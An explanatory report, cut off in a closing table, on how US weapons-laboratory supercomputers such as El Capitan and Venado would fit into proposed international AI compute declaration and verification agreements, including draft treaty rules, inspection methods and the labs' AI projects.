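# Government supercomputers at national laboratories in international AI compute declarations

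## What are these supercomputers, and what would a compute declaration contain?

National laboratories and other state institutions run some of the largest computers in the world. The fastest in the United States, El Capitan, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. TOP500 (2026), the project that ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year, put El Capitan second in June 2026, behind LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China. The top ten stayed the same in TOP500's November list. Eight of those ten contain the kind of chip also used to train AI models.

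Researchers have proposed several international agreements under which states would report their compute, meaning the processing capacity used to train or run AI models. A compute declaration is a formal statement, to other states or to an international body, of how many AI chips a state has, where they are and, in some versions, what they run. Supercomputers that hold nuclear weapons secrets complicate such agreements, because a state that signed would have to decide what to declare about them.

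### Why weapons laboratories own supercomputers

A weapons laboratory is a state laboratory that designs nuclear weapons or certifies that they work. The United States has three. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, also in New Mexico, concentrates on weapons engineering. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversees them.

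Until 1992 the laboratories tested their weapon designs by exploding them. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reports more than 1,000 American test explosions, about one a week at the height of the Cold War. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium into law, and President Clinton extended it. In late 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, and others took it to mean missile flights. Explosive tests had apparently not resumed by September 2026, since *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its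 Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reposted on the site nuclear-news, describes new test facilities as a way to do without them.

Warheads age, though, and someone has to assess whether they still work. The stockpile stewardship programme replaced explosive testing as the way to do this. Victor Reis, then an assistant secretary of energy, chaired the group that devised it, and NNSA (2024) dates its launch to 1995. In its experiments, the laboratories take X-ray images of mock implosions, compress plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction, and fire lasers at capsules of fusion fuel. Physicists compare the measurements with the predictions of their computer codes and correct the codes, which they then use to calculate how a complete warhead would behave. Simulation is therefore only part of the assessment. In NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear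 Arsenal*, a former NNSA chief scientist says the yearly assessment sent to the president also includes engineering reviews and surveillance of warhead parts.

The computing half needed machines that nobody yet sold. Planners in 1993 wanted a 10,000-fold gain over the fastest existing computers within ten years, because the last experts with test experience were about to retire. According to Reis and colleagues, that meant about twice the yearly speed-up that the chip industry expected. The laboratories worked with manufacturers on machines that split one calculation among thousands of processors, and took turns buying the next, larger one. By 2016 the programme had beaten its original speed target by a factor of 200. Demand for faster machines continues. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) mentions single calculations that take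 weeks to months even on the newest class of machine.

In 1999 Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch told the Senate that nobody had made the scientific case for maintaining the nuclear stockpile without tests. Reis and colleagues hold that the laboratories' later work answered these doubts, though Reis designed the programme and so is not a neutral judge of it.

Most of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories do no weapons design. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois belong to its Office of Science, and researchers use their large machines, Frontier and Aurora, for open science and publish the results. But secrecy varies more between machines than between laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* says the department runs separate systems for open science, for controlled but unclassified information and for classified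 data, and a weapons laboratory may have more than one kind on its site. The classified machines are secret because US law puts nuclear weapon design information in its own category, Restricted Data, which is secret by default, without an official having to classify it.

### Supercomputers, AI data centres and the chips they share

A supercomputer consists of thousands of smaller computers connected by one very fast network, so that all of them can work on a single problem. To simulate an implosion, a program divides the object into many small cells and assigns a share of them to each processor. Each processor calculates the pressure, temperature and motion in its cells a tiny instant later, exchanges results with the processors handling neighbouring cells, and repeats the process. A commercial AI data centre also holds thousands of chips, and a company training a large model connects them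 in much the same way. But much of the data centre's work consists of small separate jobs, such as answering users' questions, and the owner often rents the chips out.

AI supercomputers are also now mostly in private hands. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* puts the public sector's share of their performance at about 60% in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, called all US government spending on AI "a rounding error" beside industry's, according to GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*. Government machines are therefore a small part of what a declaration would cover, at least by volume.

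These supercomputers use the same kinds of hardware as commercial sites, so nobody could tell from the chips alone which ones simulate warheads. Simulation and AI training both consist largely of multiplying and adding long arrays of numbers, and graphics processors (GPUs) do thousands of these operations at once. El Capitan, which is used for weapons simulation, runs on AMD's MI300A chip, which the Italian energy company Eni also uses in one of its machines. Los Alamos has a system with NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips. Microsoft's Eagle, part of the company's commercial cloud, is seventh in the same ranking as El Capitan.

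GPUs that a laboratory buys for simulation will usually train AI models well, but chips tuned for AI may be poor at simulation. In 2023 the National Academies saw considerable uncertainty about whether NNSA could use such chips productively, given their lower precision and limited fast memory.

### Precision, exascale and H100-equivalents

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each value. Pi is stored as 3.141592653589793 in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) and as 3.140625 in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16). Over a simulation's many thousands of steps, such rounding errors can accumulate until the answer is useless, so weapons codes rely mainly on 64 bits. AI training tolerates lower precision and mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, which makes it faster because each value needs less memory and circuitry.

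One machine therefore has several measured speeds. Speed is given in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, that a machine performs each second. The size of a training run is given as a total in FLOP. LineShine reached 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on the standard 64-bit benchmark and 7.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on one that allows lower precision. TOP500 calls that gain modest and relates it to LineShine's design, which uses only conventional processors (CPUs) and no GPUs.

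An exascale computer performs at least 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, by convention in 64-bit arithmetic. All eight billion people on Earth, each doing one sum a second, would need about four years to match one second of its work. Fortune (2026) counts five publicly verified exascale computers: LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Germany's JUPITER.

For AI, a more convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A machine that could perform 10<sup>18</sup> 16-bit operations per second would count as roughly 1,010 H100-equivalents. An exascale machine will normally count for more, because "exascale" refers to its 64-bit speed and its 16-bit speed is higher. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* instead compares chips by their 8-bit speed where they have one, which can give a different total for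 the same hardware. States would have to agree on one of these methods before exchanging declarations.

### What a declaration says and how others check it

Most of the proposed agreements would bring existing chips under control by having states declare them on joining. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, describes the remaining work as a search for whatever the declarations left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the checking into two tasks. Other states must confirm that the declared uses of compute follow the rules and that no undeclared uses exist, whether in a hidden data centre or in spare hours at a known one.

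A declaration can have three levels of detail. At the least detailed level, a state reports that a machine exists, where it is, and who owns it. The United States has already made this information public for El Capitan.

The next level of detail is capacity, meaning how many chips a machine has and how fast it runs. Even an honest state could give several figures for speed. El Capitan measured 1.8 exaflop/s on the 64-bit benchmark but has a theoretical peak of 2.8, and its speed in 16-bit arithmetic is different again. A declaration also needs a rule about which chips count. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic, and exclude CPUs. Under a treaty with that scope, China might have nothing to declare for LineShine, the fastest computer on the list.

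The most detailed kind of declaration covers what a machine runs. It could give only the share of the machine's hours spent on AI training, or it could identify the models, data and code, which inspectors would need for the tests that Baker and colleagues describe. On a machine used for weapons work, the code and data may be Restricted Data. The AI models may be too, since Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) expects El Capitan to support AI assistants trained on classified data. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of where chips are and five include reports on how owners use them.

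Inspection is the most direct check. Outsiders visit a site and compare it with the declaration. They might count chips, note serial numbers and trace the network cables, which determine whether the chips can work as one machine. Some visits are routine. Others are challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at the request of another party to the treaty. The United States and China, the two states with the fastest machines, are discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pushing for these visits.

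Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may shroud equipment, switch off screens and keep visitors to a fixed route. In a classified computer hall, inspectors might count the cabinets and read a power meter without seeing any file names. The two sides have to negotiate how much the host can conceal while still letting inspectors gather useful evidence.

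National technical means are a state's own tools for watching other states from a distance without their permission, such as satellites, thermal cameras and signals interception. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on earlier work, say that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts and LineShine about 42, so neither would be easy to hide, but an analyst can learn very little about the calculations inside from a picture of a cooling plant.

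Chip accounting fills some of the gap. Analysts add up the chips that factories have produced and sold, subtract those that states have declared, and treat the remainder as unexplained. Epoch AI's figures suggest how large the remainder could be when only public sources are available. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, its researchers traced 15.7 million to specific companies, attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole, and could assign the other 3.4 million only to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners.

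### Declare, exclude or cap

An agreement could treat classified government machines in three ways. Under the first, the state declares them along with everything else, in as much detail as the agreement requires. Other parties could then ask to check the entry, with managed access where the site holds secrets.

The second is to leave them out under a national security exclusion, a clause that lets a state keep sites, activities or information out of declarations and inspections on security grounds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* also proposes leaving out many computers, but only those too weak for a large training run. A national security exclusion would apply regardless of a machine's computing power.

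The third is a cap, under which the state keeps its classified machines but the agreement limits how much AI work they can do. The limit could be, for example, a ceiling on total capacity across all such sites, measured in H100-equivalents, or a maximum number of FLOP for any one training run. A cap could accompany a full declaration or apply to machines that the state does not otherwise disclose.

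## Would any current rule or draft agreement require these machines to be declared?

No international agreement in force in early December 2026 requires states to declare their computing power, whether civilian or classified. Several researchers have drafted agreements that would. The most detailed draft covers all supercomputers, including those at weapons laboratories, but allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites. Existing AI laws tend to exclude national security.

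### Diplomacy in 2026

The newest American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) names six companies that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord applies to companies and puts no duty on the national laboratories.

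The proposed Manchester Compact would be an agreement between states. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced on 30 November that Britain would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It could apply to government AI projects, since states would be making the commitments. But a duty to disclose incidents would not by itself require a state to declare how many chips it owns.

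The United States and China have no agreement on declaring compute either. The talks that Atwood and Winkie reported concern visits to nuclear sites. Such visits might bring Chinese inspectors near buildings that house classified computers, but inspectors can look at a nuclear facility without receiving a list of its chips. On AI, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement does not require either country to report anything.

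The rule in force that comes closest to a compute declaration is the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023. It requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to publish yearly figures, including floor area and electricity use. It does not require them to report how many AI chips they have. Article 12 also exempts data centres that serve defence or civil protection, so France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member, can leave out the machines it uses to simulate warheads.

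### A draft treaty that covers "every supercomputer"

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until someone can show how to do it safely. Their treaty would put a coalition of states under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

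The draft covers so much because it rests on the belief that a single project anywhere could end in human extinction. On that view, exempting any class of large computers would leave a gap in the treaty, no matter who owned them.

The unit of declaration is the "covered chip cluster", which is any group of chips with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by links of more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a covered cluster, but many universities and small companies would. The examples given of covered clusters include three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building and "every supercomputer".

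This definition covers El Capitan. Sixteen H100-equivalents come to about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and El Capitan's measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic alone is more than a hundred times that. Counting in a different precision could change its declared capacity, but it would still be covered.

LineShine, which has no GPUs, is a harder case. Unlike Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues include hardware that was not designed for AI but could be effectively repurposed for it, and they see no clear line between AI chips and others. This and the words "every supercomputer" seem to cover LineShine. However, the register requires details of the *AI chips* in each cluster, so China could accept that LineShine is a covered cluster, argue that its processors are not AI chips, and file an almost empty entry. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the precise definition of an AI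 chip, which Scher and colleagues leave to an annex they did not write.

Each state would have to submit its register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each covered cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, but not what the chips run. The United States has already published much of this for El Capitan, so the declaration would mostly add serial numbers and details of the connections. Declaring an unannounced classified machine would reveal that it exists.

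Registration brings other duties. A state must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the Technical Body must approve the move. Broken and retired chips count as working ones until the body certifies their destruction. A laboratory that wanted to shred old classified hardware for security reasons would therefore need to do it under international oversight.

### Training limits and how soon large machines reach them

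Besides the register, the draft limits how much computation may go into training a model. A state may carry out training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without reporting them. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it must report the run in advance and obtain approval. The draft prohibits training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024 that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. It separately limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so a laboratory could adapt an older commercial model to its own data only within that limit.

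Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two main limits, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips working at half their peak speed. They also proposed dates by which authorities should find and register clusters of each size.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
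| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |

These dates do not quite match the treaty text, which gives 120 days for everything above 16 H100-equivalents. The mismatch affects small clusters. El Capitan has about 45,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, which puts it between the top two rows. Under the paper's plan, national officials and international staff would go to sites of that size on the first day to make sure no chips left the building.

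For a weapons laboratory, the rules on medium-sized training runs may be harder to accept than the register. Before a run between the two limits, the state must let the Technical Body's staff examine all the training code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing. The draft does require the body's access to be supervised and logged, bar inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, and list classified data among the things to be protected.

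Yet Article X obliges the Technical Body to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. If Livermore wanted to train a model on Restricted Data, it would have to show nuclear weapon design information to an organisation that shares what it learns with China. If the laboratory refused, the body could deny the run. It is hard to imagine a US government agreeing to this, or a Chinese government agreeing to the reverse. To avoid this disclosure, a laboratory could stay below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or ask for a special permission, which the draft allows for activities the body's director considers safe. Either the United States or China could veto that permission.

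### Lighter checks at sensitive sites

Article VII puts every covered cluster under continuous monitoring. The methods might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, declarations of what the chips are doing, and devices that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. If the monitoring cannot give enough assurance that nobody is using the chips for prohibited work, the owner must turn them off.

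Paragraph 5 of the article softens this for some sites by requiring the Technical Body to vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might get more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreigners and stricter security during those visits. It would still be on the register and subject to the training limits.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which exceed 16 H100-equivalents but are not used for AI. They offer paragraph 5 as a compromise, but insist that someone would still have to verify that these sites do no dangerous AI work. They also warn that states might regard different rules for different sites as unfair, which could harm the agreement.

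The compromise fits a machine that only simulates explosions. Inspectors would have little reason to suspect it of AI training, and the host would have strong reasons to keep them away, so both criteria favour light monitoring. The criteria conflict when the same machine also runs AI on secret data, as Livermore expects El Capitan to do, because the likelihood of AI use calls for closer monitoring and the sensitivity calls for less. The draft has no rule for which criterion should prevail, and the Technical Body would decide, subject to a veto by either council member. The power-off rule also has no exception for sensitive sites. Read literally, it could require the United States to shut down the computer it uses to assess its warheads if lighter monitoring proved inconclusive.

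A party that suspects another of hiding a machine may ask for a challenge inspection. The host must then give access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus. As long as the United States and China are its members, each can block a visit to its own laboratories, which are the ones the other would most want to inspect.

The proposal does not rely on inspections alone. It acknowledges that rivals may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside military facilities, which is partly why it includes asylum and legal protection for whistleblowers. According to the proposal, chip sales records should also help, since even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels. Inspectors could check samples of those records without seeing all of them. If there was credible evidence that a state was using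 a hidden cluster to develop superintelligence, the draft would let other parties destroy the hardware by force as a last resort. A state that left a secret machine off its register would therefore be taking a considerable risk, even if the machine only ran simulations.

An appendix describes possible stages for introducing these measures. In the first, the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would include the locations and capacities of data centres, but not algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Weapons laboratories would find this stage much easier to accept than the final treaty.

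### How other proposals treat state and military computers

Most other proposals cover classified sites in less detail. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, from chip registries to satellite surveillance. None is a special rule for classified state facilities. Their paper assesses only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and sovereignty problems. Still, the proposals differ in ways that would matter to a weapons laboratory.

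Baker and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, would require declarations from any organisation that owns or uses AI compute on a large scale. Their examples are AI companies and cloud providers, but they allow for the inspected party to be a government. A laboratory would therefore not be exempt just because a government owns it, though it might be if its computers were too small. They define a large cluster as one with the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, but suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be more practical because commercial AI projects have grown so much. El Capitan is well above the lower figure and well below the higher one, so states could leave the weapons laboratories' present machines out of an agreement by choosing a high threshold, without mentioning national security.

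The RAND paper also distinguishes between the data centres a state owns and how it uses them. It treats ownership as less sensitive, because a list of data centres is of little direct use to a competitor, whereas a full account of their use would include model weights and algorithms. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the paper responds that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite the same danger. Scher and colleagues cite a similar precedent, the START I treaty of 1991, under which the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified annex. A register of laboratory machines could likewise be kept secret from the public and from states outside the agreement.

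Both precedents support declaring where a machine is, but they give weaker support for declaring what it runs, and Baker and colleagues want more disclosure about that. Their method accounts for nearly all the working time of the declared chips, so that no large block of hours remains for forbidden training. The account would have to include hours of warhead simulation, although no AI rule applies to them. Baker and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as moving the simulation to chips that are poor at AI. The problem would disappear if the agreement only capped how much compute a state owned, because nobody would need to know how the state used it.

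*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier report by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, assumes that governments will be closely involved in the largest AI projects and that states will be the most capable of cheating. It exempts computers too weak for a large training run, regardless of whether a company or an army owns them. This exemption may be narrow, because if several sites with about 5,000 chips each can train one model together, inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

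States could reduce the conflict with military secrecy by keeping new AI data centres off military sites, so that inspectors have less reason to enter a base. In their treaty draft, Scher and colleagues similarly prefer to keep AI chips apart from other computer hardware, though they say this is not strictly necessary. Such a rule would come too late for El Capitan, which already stands at a weapons laboratory and uses the same chips for AI and weapons work. To comply, the Department of Energy would have to move the AI work to another machine or stop it.

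The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), assumes that security agencies will use AI and says that an agreement may have to cover them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the report proposes a registry of chip locations but no general reporting of how owners use their chips. That would be easier for a weapons laboratory than the RAND approach, but still difficult, because the Oxford proposals also include on-site inspectors, challenge inspections and cryptographic proof of what a training run involved.

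The proposals described here differ in detail, but all of them treat governments as possible violators, and none exempts a computer merely because a state runs it. However, they come from researchers designing systems that would work if states accepted them. No weapons laboratory or intelligence agency has had to negotiate over these texts, and a real negotiation would probably start with demands for exceptions.

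### AI laws that exempt national security

Governments that have written binding AI rules have insisted on exceptions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption, in Article 2(3), depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. A system that also has a civilian use comes under the Act. Even without the exemption, the Act would not produce a list of supercomputers, because it regulates AI systems and models. The nearest requirement is that a company offering a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission if it trained the model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

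The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which the United States signed, has a wider exclusion. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, provided that they respect international law and democratic institutions. The same article also excludes national defence altogether, and a weapons laboratory could rely on either provision.

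Negotiators might copy these clauses into a compute agreement, but the AI Act has a different purpose. It protects people in Europe from unsafe products and abuses of their rights, and it still does so if a defence ministry's software is exempt. A limit on training between rival states is meant to reassure each about what the other's government is doing, and an exemption for government security work would leave much of that undeclared.

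The United States briefly came closer than Europe to requiring declarations of the computers themselves. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require organisations to report the existence, location and computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. Until the department set its own definition, the duty applied to clusters in one data centre with fast links between the machines and a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for AI training.

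It is unclear whether the order covered the government's own laboratories. It applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", which is broad enough to include the private contractors that run the weapons laboratories, such as the limited liability company that runs Livermore. But the order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to obtain information and goods from industry, and its purpose was to tell the government what others were building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes the reporting as a duty on US companies. That reading seems more natural, since the Department of Energy did not need a report to learn about its own computers.

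In practice the point was moot for El Capitan, because the machine fell below the threshold. A capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what El Capitan can do in 16-bit arithmetic, though counting 8-bit operations would have brought it close to the threshold. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Even on its broadest reading, the order would have required reports only to the US government. Scher and colleagues propose that states report to one another, with a threshold about 6,000 times lower.

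## How much AI do the US weapons laboratories run?

Los Alamos runs commercial AI models on a classified supercomputer that all three weapons laboratories share. The laboratories have also used AI to design a test vehicle for the nuclear weapons programme, and Los Alamos hopes to train large models on secret weapons data. Officials have announced the main machines and some of their AI projects, so outsiders can count many of the chips, but the announcements do not give the share of computing time that goes to AI.

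### El Capitan and Lynx at Livermore

El Capitan entered the TOP500 list in November 2024 at 1.742 exaflop/s, the fastest speed measured until then. A year later, HPE (2025), which built the machine with AMD's chips, reported 1.809 exaflop/s, a gain of 4%. El Capitan still has that speed in the November 2026 list (TOP500, 2026).

According to LLNL, scientists will use El Capitan to help maintain old warheads and develop two new ones, the W87-1 for land-based missiles and the W93 for submarines. The laboratory also intended the machine for AI from the start. Its 2024 list of planned uses included discovering materials, improving designs and running "digital twins", which are computer models of particular objects that engineers update as the real objects change. The list also included the assistants trained on classified data, but a plan from 2024 doesn't show that they now exist.

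In June 2026, Livermore put a smaller machine called Lynx into production. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore deploys Lynx supercomputer for stockpile stewardship* (2026), it consists of 952 computers connected by equipment from Cornelis Networks. Lynx will run both weapons simulations and AI applications, while El Capitan handles the most demanding calculations.

NNSA has not released Lynx's full specifications. A Russian trade report, ServerNews' *В США заработал суперкомпьютер Lynx с интерконнектом Cornelis Omni-Path CN5000* (2026), identifies Lynx's servers as two Dell models. Both are general-purpose servers that normally rely on CPUs, so Lynx may contain few or no AI accelerators. A treaty that counted only AI accelerators could therefore leave out Lynx, even if Livermore ran AI on it every day.

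### Venado and its successors at Los Alamos

El Capitan has about 18 times as many chips suited to AI as Venado, but Venado's AI use is better documented. HPE built Venado in 2024 with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, and 920 CPU-only chips. In August 2025, it was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

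During its first year, Venado was an open research machine that scientists used to study materials, disease treatments and the resilience of power grids. Los Alamos moved it to a classified network in 2025, as the laboratory says it had always planned. A declaration made in 2024 would have listed Venado as an open machine, but by late 2025 the same chips would have been doing classified work. If a treaty treated classified computers differently, states would have to report moves between open and classified networks as well as hardware purchases.

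In August 2025 Los Alamos announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. NNSA (2025) described the software more loosely as OpenAI's latest "o-series" models. Los Alamos's director, Thom Mason, called the deployment the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer. Staff at Livermore and Sandia can also use Venado.

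Officials named plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats as research topics for Venado. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting head, gave more everyday examples of the agency's AI work, such as analysing measurements, planning experiments and running facilities. Los Alamos also reported hundreds of applications of OpenAI models across the national laboratories, but that figure includes scientific as well as national security work and does not separate out applications that ran on classified machines.

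Los Alamos will get two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) announced in July that HPE would build both on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which is newer than the hardware in Venado. The laboratory expected a first CPU server for testing that summer, and NNSA expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. The machines will run simulations and "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself. The announcement does not give their speed or number of chips, or specify which will do classified work.

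### What the laboratories use AI for

OpenAI trained o3 before Los Alamos loaded it onto Venado. The laboratory is only running the model, which specialists call inference. The numerical limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues apply to training. Under an agreement like this, a laboratory can get a very capable model from a company and run it without being subject to those limits, although the laboratory's chips would still appear on the register.

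The most detailed public example of AI in weapons work is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced in June. Brandon Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, an essay in the magazine War on the Rocks, that the vehicle measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories developed it with NNSA's factory in Kansas City, using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. In May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet (about 9,800 metres) over an Army test range in Utah, and NNSA called both tests successful.

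The designers used what Williams calls a frontier commercial AI model, which he does not name. Its developer licensed it to government laboratories with safeguards configured for national security work, so it could help with tasks the public version might refuse. The laboratories loaded it onto classified computers with no connection to outside networks, which keeps its answers within the government.

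Venado and El Capitan both contributed to the design, but neither Williams nor NNSA explains which machine did what. El Capitan may have run the AI model, or it may have only simulated the designs that the model proposed on Venado. Aires Tide is therefore weaker evidence about AI on El Capitan than it first appears.

NNSA says the project was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Its announcement includes no budget, schedule or named project for comparison, so an outsider cannot check either number. Even if both are right, they do not measure AI's contribution, because the team changed its design and manufacturing methods at the same time. 3D printing alone can save a lot of money on a vehicle made in small numbers, and the comparison with traditional *manufacturing* suggests that printing accounts for much of the saving.

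The laboratories have shown that they can design such a vehicle with AI's help, build it and drop it from a great height. Designing a warhead and certifying that it works is much harder. NNSA itself calls Aires Tide a proof of concept, and Williams says it is significant for what the method could do for later systems.

His plans for those systems go well beyond maintaining old warheads. He wants AI to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production, and he wants NNSA to devise weapons that are not in its current programme. He distinguishes this design work from the decision to use nuclear weapons, which he says belongs to the president alone. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Sandia is also developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control.

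The laboratories also want to train models. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a flyer from Los Alamos National Laboratory's government affairs office, proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models". The flyer asks for sustained investment, so it is a funding pitch rather than a progress report. CSIS says that a 2025 law gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 for national laboratories and companies to develop AI models together.

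Weapons laboratories can offer AI companies data in return. They hold decades of experimental records, and their supercomputers can produce new data by simulating events that are hard to measure. CSIS describes a cycle in which an AI model helps choose what to simulate, the supercomputer runs the simulation, and the results become training data for the next model. This cycle would complicate any declaration of how a supercomputer's time is used, because a laboratory could truthfully report a month of physics simulation whose main purpose was to produce data for an AI model.

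### The Genesis Mission and the larger machines

Aires Tide was also NNSA's first demonstration for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models in a single research system. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the mission's goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads the mission and has disputed reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it.

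Most of the Genesis Mission seems to be civilian science. The programme had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Two of the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead 13 projects. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) puts the programme's total cost at $5 billion and lists fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals among the two laboratories' topics. An AI project that runs on a weapons laboratory's machine is therefore not necessarily about weapons.

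The largest AI machines the department has announced are for Oak Ridge and Argonne, which do not design weapons. The table compares these machines with those at the weapons laboratories.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | about 45,000 AMD MI300A | running |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper | running on a classified network |
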